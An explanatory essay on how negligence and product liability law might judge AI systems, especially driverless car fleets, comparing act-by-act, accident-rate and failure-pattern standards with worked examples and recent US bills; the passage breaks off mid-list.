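# Judging AI by its accident rate: negligence standards set against a human baseline

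## What negligence law asks, and what an accident rate measures

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Judges developed it around human conduct, such as a motorist looking at a phone instead of the road or a surgeon amputating the wrong leg. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same work, including driving taxis, delivering food and helping read medical scans, and some injure people while doing it.

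Some robots have better safety records than the people they replace. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, summarises a study of 25.3 million miles driven by cars from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent below the level for the general driving population. There were still some claims, and other kinds of robots have led to claims too. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported on a woman suing over injuries she blames on a delivery robot, and on a New Jersey cyclist who planned to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company after a robot allegedly struck him.

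Suppose an AI system injures someone, who then sues. The injured person argues that a careful human would never have done what the system did. The maker replies that the system injures fewer people than humans doing the same work. Both can be true, so the court needs a rule for which one decides the case. Under an act test, the court asks whether a reasonable human would have avoided the particular act that caused the harm. Under a rate test, the court compares how often the system causes harm per unit of activity with a baseline. This is usually the human baseline, the rate of harm caused by people doing the same activity in the same conditions.

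Selbst (2020) argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI may reduce the number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure unable to recover any damages in negligence. He was writing mainly about software that advises doctors and other professionals.

### The four elements

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove duty, breach, injury and causation. The details vary because US tort law is mostly state law.

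Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff some care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that modern courts treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that most defendants do not contest it.

Damage means an injury that the law recognises, usually to someone's body or property. Risk alone is not enough. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project begun in 2024 to draft principles for courts and legislatures, covers only bodily injury and property damage. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors leading it, explained at the launch that there was not yet enough AI case law to restate.

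Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, and that the connection between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such harm. When a driverless car steers into a highway barrier, Choi sees little doubt that the automated driving caused the crash. But the breach itself must have caused the injury, and the developer may argue that extra safety measures would not have prevented the crash. If that is right, omitting those measures did not cause the injury.

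A low accident rate matters mainly to the question of breach, which is the failure to meet the required standard of care. A maker who cites a low rate is denying that anything fell below that standard, and rarely disputes that the car hit the plaintiff or that the plaintiff is hurt.

### The reasonable person

The standard of care in negligence law is what a reasonable person would have done. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on legal rules for driverless cars, uses the definition from the English case *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), which says that negligence is failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the underlying norm more simply as appropriate care around other people's bodies and property.

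The standard is objective. Choi points out that it is the same for a professional racing driver and a newly licensed teenager, so the teenager cannot plead inexperience. He also separates ordinary care, which is how people usually behave, from reasonable care, which is how they should behave. A whole industry can fall short of reasonable care if all of its members skip the same precaution. (Doctors and lawyers are an exception, because courts generally measure them against the customs of their profession.)

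This distinction makes it hard to infer carelessness from an accident rate. The human baseline describes how people usually behave, and it includes people who drive drunk, tired or too fast, which the reasonable person does not do. A good record also does not excuse a particular lapse. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting has breached the duty of care, even after twenty years without a crash.

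A driverless car has no driver to judge, so the standard must be adapted before it can apply to a machine. *Mind the Gaps* suggests comparing the vehicle's behaviour with what one would expect of a human driver given the same task. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a similar idea from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, which uses an attentive and unimpaired human driver as the comparison.

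Scholars disagree about whether a court can do this without knowing how the software reached its decision. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), think it can in many settings, including self-driving cars, because reasonableness is an objective standard that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more doubtful about calling a machine negligent. A model may produce a medical diagnosis with no intelligible deliberation behind it, which leaves little to assess except that the answer was wrong. He describes using error rates as a tempting way around this problem, but rejects it for general-purpose models. For driving, Abraham and Sharkey seem to have the stronger argument, because a court can compare a car's speed, position and braking with what a person would have done, whatever happened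 in the software.

### The Hand formula

A person can take reasonable care without taking every possible precaution. The American judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to say how much care is enough, in a case about a barge called the *Anna C*. On a January afternoon in 1944, the barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

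Was the barge's owner careless because he was away? Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving a precaution out if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the risk rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The ruling itself was narrow: in those conditions the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse for the absence. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss.

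Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 a year and removes a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $100,000 accident. The expected yearly loss, P × L, is 0.02 × $100,000, or $2,000. The $1,000 burden is smaller, so leaving out the precaution is careless. If the chance were only 0.5 per cent, P × L would be $500, and a reasonable person could do without the precaution.

The Hand formula applies to one precaution at a time and does not include the defendant's overall record. A company whose cars crash a quarter as often as human drivers may still be negligent under the formula if it left out a $1,000 fix that would have prevented $2,000 of expected harm. If no remaining fix is worth its cost, a company may not be negligent even though its cars crash more often than human drivers.

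### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, the defendant pays regardless of how much care it took. Under the purest form of the rule, the maker of an AI system would pay for all the harm the system causes.

Products liability, which holds sellers responsible for defective goods, is called strict liability but is usually not fully strict. The plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, as in Selbst's standard example of the exploding soda bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint itself, and courts use two tests to identify one. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh costs and benefits and ask whether the maker failed to use a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product reasonably safe.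 Under the consumer expectations test, they ask whether the product was as safe as its users could legitimately expect. Sellers can also be liable for failing to warn.

Design defect is the important category for AI, because an error in software that every car in a fleet runs is an error in the design. The risk-utility test closely resembles the Hand formula, and Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of products liability.

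Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in US law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that many US courts have historically confined products liability to tangible goods, while some have recently extended it to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court treated a chatbot as a product for claims based on defects such as an alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on the chatbot's words. The European Union's new directive includes software in the definition of a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. In the United States, by Ramakrishnan's account, ordinary negligence is still the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

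Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another. If an employee carelessly causes a collision while driving on company business, the employer may have to pay, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Some scholars would treat AI systems like employees. But an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong, so a court would have to decide whether the AI system's own behaviour was careless.

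Ramakrishnan objects that this can direct attention to the wrong party. He imagines a chatbot that relies on a database supplied by its developer and tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The chatbot may have been careful, given the information it had, while the developer may have been careless in supplying a bad database. He argues that it would be absurd to excuse the developer because the chatbot was careful.

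### Rate and exposure

A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which they occurred. Exposure is normally miles driven for cars, and might be scans read for a diagnostic system. We can learn very little from a count without knowing the exposure, because a fleet with ten times the crashes of another may have driven twenty times as far.

The kind of harm matters as much, and an accident rate is close to useless as a legal standard unless it defines "accident". *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives US figures for 2018 of 6.73 million crashes and 36,560 deaths over 3.24 trillion miles. Those drivers therefore had about 208 crashes per 100 million miles that year but only 1.13 deaths, and the paper puts injuries at 78 over the same distance. Counting smaller events raises the rate further. *Initial Indications* cites an estimate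 that human ride-hail drivers have one crash per 15,414 miles, or roughly 6,500 per 100 million, and one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles.

It also matters whether an accident rate counts every crash a vehicle was in or only those it caused. In July 2026 a woman was critically injured in a Los Angeles crash involving a Waymo car. *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) gives Waymo's account, which is that another car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. A count of every crash the Waymo was in would include this one, but on those facts a negligence claim against Waymo would probably fail, because nothing suggests that its car did anything a careful driver would have avoided.

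### One fleet under three rules

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules can differ. A fleet of driverless cars travels 100 million miles a year and causes 100 injury crashes. Human drivers would have caused 400 over the same distance in the same conditions. Of the fleet's 100 crashes, 70 would have happened even to the most attentive human driver, and an attentive human would have avoided the other 30. The human crash rate in this example is well above the US average for 2018.

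So the human baseline is 4 injury crashes per million miles, and the fleet's rate is 1. We assume that each crash injures one person, who sues the maker.

| Rule | When the maker pays | Crashes paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The fleet caused the injury | 100 |
| Act test | A reasonable human would have avoided the crash | 30 |
| Rate test set at the human baseline | The fleet's rate is above the human rate | 0 |

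If the average loss were $200,000, strict liability would cost the maker $20 million a year, or 20 cents a mile. The act test would cost it $6 million, or 6 cents a mile. The rate test would cost it nothing, and all 100 injured people would have to seek compensation from other sources, such as their own insurance. Vicarious liability would give the same result as the act test if the court held the software to the standard of a human driver.

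The fleet's advantage of 300 crashes is a net figure. If none of the 30 avoidable crashes would have happened with humans driving, the fleet has prevented 330 injuries and caused 30 new ones, mostly to different people. If inattentive human drivers would have had some of those 30 crashes anyway, both numbers are smaller by the same amount.

The table has no row for design defect because the example doesn't list the possible changes to the software, the cost of each, and the crashes each would prevent. The number of crashes caused by a design defect could be lower than 30, if some of the avoidable crashes have no affordable fix. It could also be higher, because sensors that work in the dark might have prevented, at low cost, some of the 70 crashes that no human driver could have avoided. The act test would not make the maker liable for any of those 70, since it holds the car only to what a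 human could do.

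## Choosing what to judge: the act, the failure pattern or the whole record

In the example, the fleet's maker pays for 30 crashes under the act test and for none under the rate test, although the cars and the crashes are the same. The tests differ in how much driving the court looks at. A court could look at the few seconds before one crash, a year of driving by every car in the fleet, or something in between, such as every turn the cars made across a cycle lane. With human drivers, courts nearly always look at the few seconds before the crash.

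### Why courts judge one lapse at a time

A long clean record does not excuse a single lapse, even one less blatant than texting at the wheel. In *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, Grady (1994) describes more ordinary lapses as "compliance errors", which are inadvertent failures to take a precaution that must be taken repeatedly, such as looking out for pedestrians. Everyone makes them. He quotes an estimate from a 1962 book on road accidents that a driver makes one error every two miles but has a collision only once in 61,000 miles, which is about 30,000 errors for every collision.

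Courts use the Hand formula to decide how good a precaution must be and how often someone must take it. In Grady's example, an airline does not need a cargo door as strong as a bank vault's, and it need not inspect the door twice before take-off if the second inspection would cost more than it saved. But if one inspection per flight is the right number and an inspector forgets one, the court will not ask whether remembering every time, over a whole career, would have been worth the effort. Grady thinks it would not be, because perfect consistency is extremely burdensome even for careful people. He compares it to tennis, where a champion who tried to eliminate every unforced error would have to play so cautiously that she would lose.

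People are therefore liable for some lapses that reasonable effort would not have prevented, which Grady describes as a pocket of strict liability inside negligence law. In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.* (1931), a roller coaster employee had to brake each car by hand before a curve. He failed to do so once, the car left the track, and the court treated that failure as negligence in itself. Some courts are more lenient. In *Myers v. Beem* (1985), a lawyer who had forgotten to file his client's lawsuit in time told the jury that he had made a mistake. The jury found for him, and the appeals court agreed that lawyers need not be infallible.

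Grady believes the roller coaster rule is the usual one, though he calls his evidence modest. He knew of no motorist who had escaped liability for running a red light by calling it an innocent mistake. Courts do excuse people who faint or sneeze at the wheel, and they are lenient about mistakes in an emergency that someone else created. Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, describe a rare case in which a jury excused ordinary inattention, by a police officer who hit the car ahead while looking away to hang up his radio microphone.

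Grady gives a practical explanation for why courts ignore a driver's good record. A lapse by a careful driver looks the same as a lapse by a careless one, and an injured pedestrian has no way to rebut the driver's claim to have been watching the road until the lapse. To excuse careful drivers, a court would have to judge each driver's character, with friends and colleagues testifying about the driver's habits.

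Cooter and Porat would like courts to try a "lapse defense" in certain cases. It would excuse a defendant who had taken reasonable care beforehand to make a lapse less likely or less serious, such as by sleeping well before a long drive or aiming for 65 miles per hour where the limit is 70. They distinguish these earlier precautions from those that matter at the moment of danger, such as staying under the speed limit. They see more to gain from the defense in medicine than in driving. Doctors benefit others, so making them pay for unavoidable lapses discourages useful work, whereas driving endangers others and some discouragement is welcome.

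The rate test works much like a lapse defence for machines. A maker that cites its low crash rate argues that it took enough care in designing and testing the car, and that it should not have to pay for the occasional failure. The maker also has far better evidence than a motorist, because the cars record what their sensors detected and how they responded, and the maker can count the fleet's miles and crashes. Grady's practical reason for ignoring the record is therefore much weaker for a fleet than for a person.

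But software usually repeats its mistakes, whereas a tired inspector forgets at random. Software that misreads one stopped school bus will probably misread the next one in similar conditions until somebody changes it. *Mackey v. Allen* (1965), one of Grady's cases, involved both kinds of failure. A visitor looking for a medical clinic opened the wrong door and fell down the basement stairs. A pharmacist in the building had forgotten to lock the door, which was a compliance error. The clinic had never put up a warning sign, although another woman had fallen the same way a few weeks earlier. The court held both liable, but only the missing sign was a lasting omission, for which a court could weigh the cost of a sign against the danger.

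Most software errors resemble the missing sign. But a driverless fleet still depends on people who can forget things, such as the technicians who clean its sensors, and their errors would fall under the roller coaster rule.

### A wrong to one person, or a total cost

Philosophers of tort law give a different reason for ignoring the record, one that would hold even if gathering evidence were free. *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2020) describes tort law as a practice of corrective justice, in which liability connects one defendant and one plaintiff as the doer and the sufferer of the same harm. The defendant owes repair to the person he wronged, and whatever good he did for other people is no part of that relationship. Civil recourse theory, developed by the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, emphasizes the victim's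 right to demand redress from whoever wronged her, and it also gives no weight to benefits to strangers.

*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) applied similar reasoning against a plaintiff. Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his package of fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing farther down the platform. She lost because any carelessness was towards the man with the package, not her. It would be odd to let a defendant rely on a benefit to somebody else when a plaintiff cannot rely on a wrong done to somebody else.

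Suppose one of the 30 people hurt in avoidable crashes is a cyclist, and a car from the fleet turned across her path when any attentive driver would have seen her. On the corrective-justice view, her claim stands even though the fleet had 300 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. The 70 people whose crashes no human could have avoided have no such claim, because a careful driver would have hit them too.

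The maker might reply that the cyclist benefited from the fleet too. If it lowered everyone's risk equally, she was a quarter as likely to be hurt as she would have been among human drivers. But a man who pays for traffic lights at a dangerous junction, and a year later hits someone there while driving and looking at his phone, would still have to compensate the victim, even though his lights had made her safer. The maker's reply therefore seems wrong as an account of existing law.

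Identifying the wrongdoer is harder for corrective justice. Huberman sets out the argument that machine learning can break the link between defendant and plaintiff, because the harm may not trace back to anything a designer, manufacturer or user did wrong. A court that finds the car drove carelessly still needs a reason to hold the company liable. Cooter and Porat repeat the old objection that a person who lapses no more often than anyone else, and happens to hurt somebody, is arguably no worse than those who lapsed and hurt nobody. This objection about luck applies to human drivers as much as to software companies, and courts have long imposed liability despite it.

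Economists start from the total cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law should minimise the sum of the costs of accidents and of preventing them. At $200,000 a crash, the fleet causes $20 million of harm a year, where human drivers would have caused $80 million. An economist would want the cars on the road unless building and running them cost over $60 million a year more.

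A maker whose cars meet the human baseline should not automatically escape liability. Suppose 12 of the 30 avoidable crashes, costing $2.4 million, happen when the cars turn across a cyclist's path, and a software change costing $500,000 a year would prevent them all. Under a rate test set at the human baseline, the maker pays for none of these crashes, so liability gives it no reason to make the change. Under the act test, the maker pays for them all, so it saves $1.9 million by making the change, and the total cost is lower than under the rate test.

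Nor would the act test wipe out the fleet's advantage over human drivers. If human carelessness would have caused 300 of the 400 human crashes, human drivers would owe $60 million, or 60 cents a mile, against the fleet's 6 cents. (The gap would be smaller in practice if injured people collect less from ordinary motorists than from a large company, as seems likely.)

The economic case against the act test is that it charges the maker for crashes that no affordable change would prevent, which makes no one safer. The maker becomes an insurer, and Grady points out that liability is an expensive form of insurance because lawyers, judges and trials cost more than claims adjusters.

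### Machines fail in different accidents

Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of tort law, objects that the human-driver test is wrong for machines, because machines and people have different kinds of accidents. A computer does not get drunk or fall asleep, but it may misread a scene that any person would understand at a glance. Under the human-driver test, a machine is judged on the accidents that a person would have avoided, which are the ones where it is weakest, and its strengths elsewhere don't count in its favor. A fleet could have a quarter as many crashes as human drivers and still fail the test 30 times a year. To pass every time, a car would have to match a careful human in every situation, and Wagner thinks machines cannot do this.

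The unfairness is easier to see if we imagine courts judging human drivers by what a computer would have done. A woman who failed to see a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road would be negligent because a self-driving car's sensors would have detected him. A man who was checking his left side when a child ran out from the right would also be negligent, because the sensors cover all directions at once. We would not ordinarily call either driver's conduct careless.

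Wagner would have courts assess how the system performs overall, and Mark Geistfeld also looks at driving across the whole fleet. (Whether the best available algorithm should then set the standard is a separate matter.)

Even people cannot meet the human standard, which weakens the complaint that machines cannot meet it. Grady's motorist makes an error every two miles, and she must pay whenever one hurts somebody. She buys insurance and keeps driving, and a fleet operator can do the same.

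Wagner is more convincing in saying that human abilities are a poor guide to what a machine should be able to do. The act test excuses the 70 crashes even though some were cheaply preventable, which is a good reason to judge machines by what machines can do. It is not obviously a reason to judge them by their whole record, because a court could ask what a well-designed machine would have done in one kind of situation.

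### What a good average can hide

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen want to keep the human standard. Their paper *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) proposes a legal category called the "computer driver". This deliberate fiction would leave liability under the states' existing law on drivers, instead of moving it to the federal government, which regulates vehicle equipment. The computer driver would owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach.

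Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a man sleeping in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer invited him to, when his car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. A human driver who did that would almost certainly be negligent, and they do not think a low death rate across the fleet is a reason to treat the computer differently. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also expect ordinary negligence claims to be cheaper than product-liability claims when a car has plainly driven badly. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, likewise argues that courts can handle robot accidents with conventional fault rules, which do not need replacing.

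In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman applies this approach to a real crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a pedestrian, who ended up underneath a Cruise robotaxi. He argues that the robotaxi should have been more cautious before the collision, because it accelerated towards her in a crosswalk when the other car was predictably about to hit her. He also argues that it should not have moved while she was underneath it. Both criticisms concern what the robotaxi did in those few seconds, and Koopman calls statistical arguments about safety irrelevant to them.

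This accurately describes how courts treat people, but it is incomplete as an argument about fleets. Courts ignore a motorist's record partly because they cannot check it, and they can check a fleet's. Koopman and Widen's better arguments are about what an average can hide.

An overall accident rate can conceal bad driving. Automated vehicles could cut pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, for example, while every remaining death happened because a car rolled through a stop sign. The rate can also conceal a shift of risk from one group to another. Deaths might fall by half, but every remaining victim might be a child getting on or off a school bus. The researcher Noah Goodall doubts that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives on balance.

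The cyclists in the running example could be such a group. The fleet hits 12 of them a year while turning. If human drivers would have hit only 4 in that way over the same distance, the fleet has tripled the danger to cyclists from turning cars, even though its overall crash rate is a quarter of the human rate. Cyclists could reasonably object to being put at greater risk for the sake of other people's safety.

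It is less clear how far to take this objection. A European Commission report of 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Applied strictly, that rule would keep Goodall's vehicle off the road even though it would save 900 lives. The rule's effect also depends on how finely one divides the population, because almost any new technology will make some small group worse off. Koopman and Widen reach a narrower conclusion. They would minimise risk transfer in general, and rule it out where the people who bear it are disadvantaged or vulnerable.

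A fleet can even have a better average safety record than human drivers when its computer drives worse than a person. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, only because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. A person driving the same car would be safer still. They call this a risk subsidy, and there is some evidence that it happens. Goodall estimated that, after adjustments, early users of one driver-assistance feature had 11 per cent more crashes with it on than off, although the cars' overall record was reportedly much better than that of the US fleet.

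Judging act by act can also miss harm, as Koopman and Widen recognise. If robotaxis braked suddenly for no visible reason, other drivers might run into the back of them twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The driver behind would be blamed each time, so no single crash would legally be the robotaxi's fault, even though the robotaxis were causing crashes. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated vehicles to do better than people in total crashes as well as in crashes where they are at fault. They consider a better average necessary but not sufficient.

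### Judging the failure pattern

The sudden braking is a failure pattern, a type of error that one system repeats. A court or regulator can judge it without judging the fleet's whole record or deciding who was to blame in any single collision.

Safety regulators already work roughly this way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can act against a vehicle that poses an unreasonable risk. By Koopman and Widen's account, it usually does so by seeking a recall over one dangerous behaviour or design fault, such as rolling through stop signs. It considers how severe and how likely the harm is, how useful the product is, and whether a feasible alternative exists. Banning a vehicle because of its overall crash rate would depart sharply from past practice. British regulators ask whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which also leads them to ask whether the maker could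 have reduced a particular risk further.

To apply a failure-pattern test, one groups incidents by what the system did and in what situation, estimates how much harm each group causes in a year, and then asks whether the maker could have prevented that harm at a lower cost. This applies the Hand formula to a type of error and closely resembles the risk-utility test for a design defect. The table divides the fleet's 100 crashes into groups, again using invented figures.

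| Type of crash | Crashes a year | Yearly harm | Yearly cost of a fix | Act test | Failure-pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning across a cyclist's path | 12 | $2.4 million | $0.5 million | Maker pays | Maker pays |
| Misreading temporary lanes at roadworks | 10 | $2 million | $3 million | Maker pays | Maker does not pay |
| Isolated errors that a human would have avoided | 8 | $1.6 million | No known fix | Maker pays | Maker does not pay |
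| Hitting pedestrians whom no human could have seen in the dark | 15 | $3 million | $1 million | Maker does not pay | Maker pays |
| Other crashes that no human could have avoided | 55 | $11 million | More than the harm | Maker does not pay | Maker does not pay |

The act test costs the maker $6 million a year and the failure-pattern test $5.4 million, a difference the maker might hardly notice. But the tests compensate mostly different people, and only the 12 cyclists receive compensation under both. The failure-pattern test adds the 15 pedestrians hit in the dark, which answers Wagner's complaint that human ability is the wrong measure. It also drops 18 people whom a careful human driver would not have hurt. Believers in corrective justice would say the maker owes each of them compensation, whatever a fix would have cost.

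Any new danger a fix creates should count against it. If the cars stop for every shape that might be a cyclist, other drivers will rear-end them more often, and the maker will have to subtract those crashes from the 12 that the fix prevents.

The failure-pattern test needs less data than a full comparison with human drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine a series of crashes at emergency scenes, in which public pressure forces the manufacturer to update its software before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse there. Under the failure-pattern test, the manufacturer could have a duty to make that update anyway, because the test depends on how much harm the error causes and how much it would cost to correct. How often people make the same error is useful evidence, but the manufacturer can be liable without it.

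The main difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe a pattern. "Turning across a cyclist's path at dusk on a wet road" may cover a single crash, in which case judging the pattern differs little from judging one act. "Collisions" covers every crash, so judging that pattern means judging the whole record. A plaintiff will look for a description that makes a cheap fix seem obvious, while the maker will prefer one broad enough to set the error against thousands of uneventful trips.

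Courts have faced this problem when deciding whether an injury was foreseeable. Huberman compares two favourite examples of English-speaking courts, both involving burns from an unexpected explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open with warning lamps beside it, and children set off an explosion by knocking a lamp into the hole. The judges described the risk broadly, as burning, and the injured child won. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid and caused an explosion. The judges described the risk narrowly, as burns from splashing, and the injured worker lost. Both decisions may be defensible, but they offer little guidance in predicting the next one.

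If one change to a car's software would prevent a set of crashes, it makes sense to treat them as one pattern, even if they happened in different weather and on different kinds of road. But the failure-pattern test will not help the first person hurt by an error that nobody had noticed. A faulty update can also reach every car on the same night, so many people may be hurt before the maker has a pattern to study. The test is therefore better at identifying what a maker should repair than at deciding, on its own, who receives compensation.

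### Bills that judge software as if it were a person

In January 2025 Representative Lauren Carson and two colleagues tried to write the act test into Rhode Island law by introducing H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*. The bill would have made the developer of a large AI model liable, however careful the developer had been, when the model injured someone other than its user through "conduct that, if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind", would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The claim would have failed if the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

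Some torts depend on what the defendant knew or intended. For these, under H 5224, the court would presume that the system had the relevant state of mind if a person who acted as it did would have had it. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption, but could not argue that AI systems have no mental states.

The bill also gave developers two defences. A developer could escape this liability by proving that the model had met "the standard of care applicable to humans who perform the same function". A low overall error rate would probably not have been enough, because the human standard applies to conduct on the particular occasion. The other defence covered what the bill called a capabilities failure, in which a system performs less well than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a person. An example might be a diagnostic system that missed a tumour no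 competent doctor would have spotted.

H 5224 and its opponents both described this as strict liability. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that a model's original developer has little or no control over how other companies use it. But the developer would pay only if the model behaved as a careless or malicious person would, which makes the scheme closer to an employer's liability for its employees.

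The sponsors of H 5224 wanted to help victims whom nobody currently has to compensate. *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), a statement from the Rhode Island General Assembly, explains that victims are unlikely to recover damages from a user who did nothing wrong and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. Carson mentioned self-driving cars as one reason to act. However, the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and certain versions derived from them, so it may have missed much of the software that drives cars.

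Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that June, with almost the same wording. The last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) is a referral to the science and technology committee in January 2026. In March 2025, a Rhode Island Senate committee recommended holding that state's companion bill for further study, and FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) lists no later action. H 5224 evidently did not pass either, because Carson introduced another bill in February 2026 to add the same section to the state's laws.

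The new bill, H 8052 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026), extends liability by dropping the computing threshold and protecting users as well as bystanders. But it also makes each of the two defences an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". Under the 2025 version, meeting the human standard protected a developer only from the new form of liability, so an injured person could still sue for ordinary negligence or a defective product. The 2026 version apparently gives the developer a defence against those suits too.

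Under the bill, the car's maker would owe nothing to the 15 pedestrians hit in the dark, even though a $1 million fix would have prevented $3 million of harm. No human driver could have seen them, so the car met the human standard. The bill could also protect the careless developer in Ramakrishnan's mushroom example, whose chatbot makes careful use of a bad database. The defence might not reach that far, because it refers to a "covered model", a term that the 2026 bill no longer defines. As of June 2026, LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its introduction.

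## Writing the rule: the main proposals for a statistical standard

The Rhode Island bills would write the act test into law. A legislature that preferred the rate test would have more to decide: which people the AI must be safer than, by how much, who must produce the numbers, and what a maker gains by passing or loses by failing. Three law professors have written rules detailed enough to apply to the running example, and they disagree most about what a maker gains by passing.

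### A duty met at twice human safety

Mark Geistfeld made his proposal in 2017, seven years before the American Law Institute began its AI project, with him among the leaders. A court trying a case about a crash between two motorists learns little from how other people drive, because each driver is different. He argues that a driverless fleet in effect has a single driver, the operating system, which determines how every car steers and brakes. So if a car crashes while that system is working properly, the court should look at data for the whole fleet, regardless of what happened in that crash.

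Under his rule, a maker would meet its duty to design reasonably safe driving software if tests before sale showed the fleet to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The comparison covers all conventional traffic, including the worst drivers. Ordinarily a plaintiff has to prove that a design is defective, but here the burden falls on the maker in practice, because its protection depends on test data that only it can supply. A maker that passes the test and warns buyers about the remaining risk is not liable for crashes caused by software that is working as designed.

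In the running example, human drivers would have caused 400 injury crashes over the fleet's 100 million miles, so the limit is 200. The fleet causes 100 and passes easily. Waymo's cars would also pass, if the insurance study described earlier is a fair guide and data from real service can be used in place of tests. Their injury claims in that study were 92 per cent below the human level, or about a twelfth of the human rate.

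Some margin over the human average makes sense, because that average falls short of reasonable care. A factor of two would match reasonable care if carelessness caused half of all crashes, since drivers would crash half as often without it. But Geistfeld also believes that driver error causes the vast majority of crashes, which seems to point to a larger factor. If error caused 94 per cent of crashes, as people often claim, a car that made no errors would be nearly 17 times as safe as a human driver. Pankey (2023) cites criticism of that figure as misleading, and a driver's mistake may be only the last of several causes, after a badly designed junction or a worn tyre. The evidence on human error therefore supports requiring a margin but doesn't establish how large it should be.

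Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposed a much larger one in June 2026. It wants automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* describes the proposal as a certification standard. The running example's fleet would fail it, since the limit would be 40 crashes. A maker that fails Geistfeld's test loses a defence in court, whereas failing this standard would keep the fleet out of full service, and human drivers would go on having the 300 extra crashes a year.

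Geistfeld's duty to warn would require the maker to show buyers the yearly premium for insuring one of its cars, which insurers would calculate from the fleet's data. Suppose a car in the running example travels 12,000 miles a year. At 20 cents of harm a mile, the premium would have to be at least $2,400. For a human-driven car on the same roads, it would be $9,600. Buyers could compare those prices without understanding a page of test results. But the cyclist whom the car hits didn't buy it and never saw the premium, so it is hard to see how the warning answers her claim.

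A maker that passes the test would still be liable in several situations:

- If a physical part fails, such as a brake, the maker is strictly liable.
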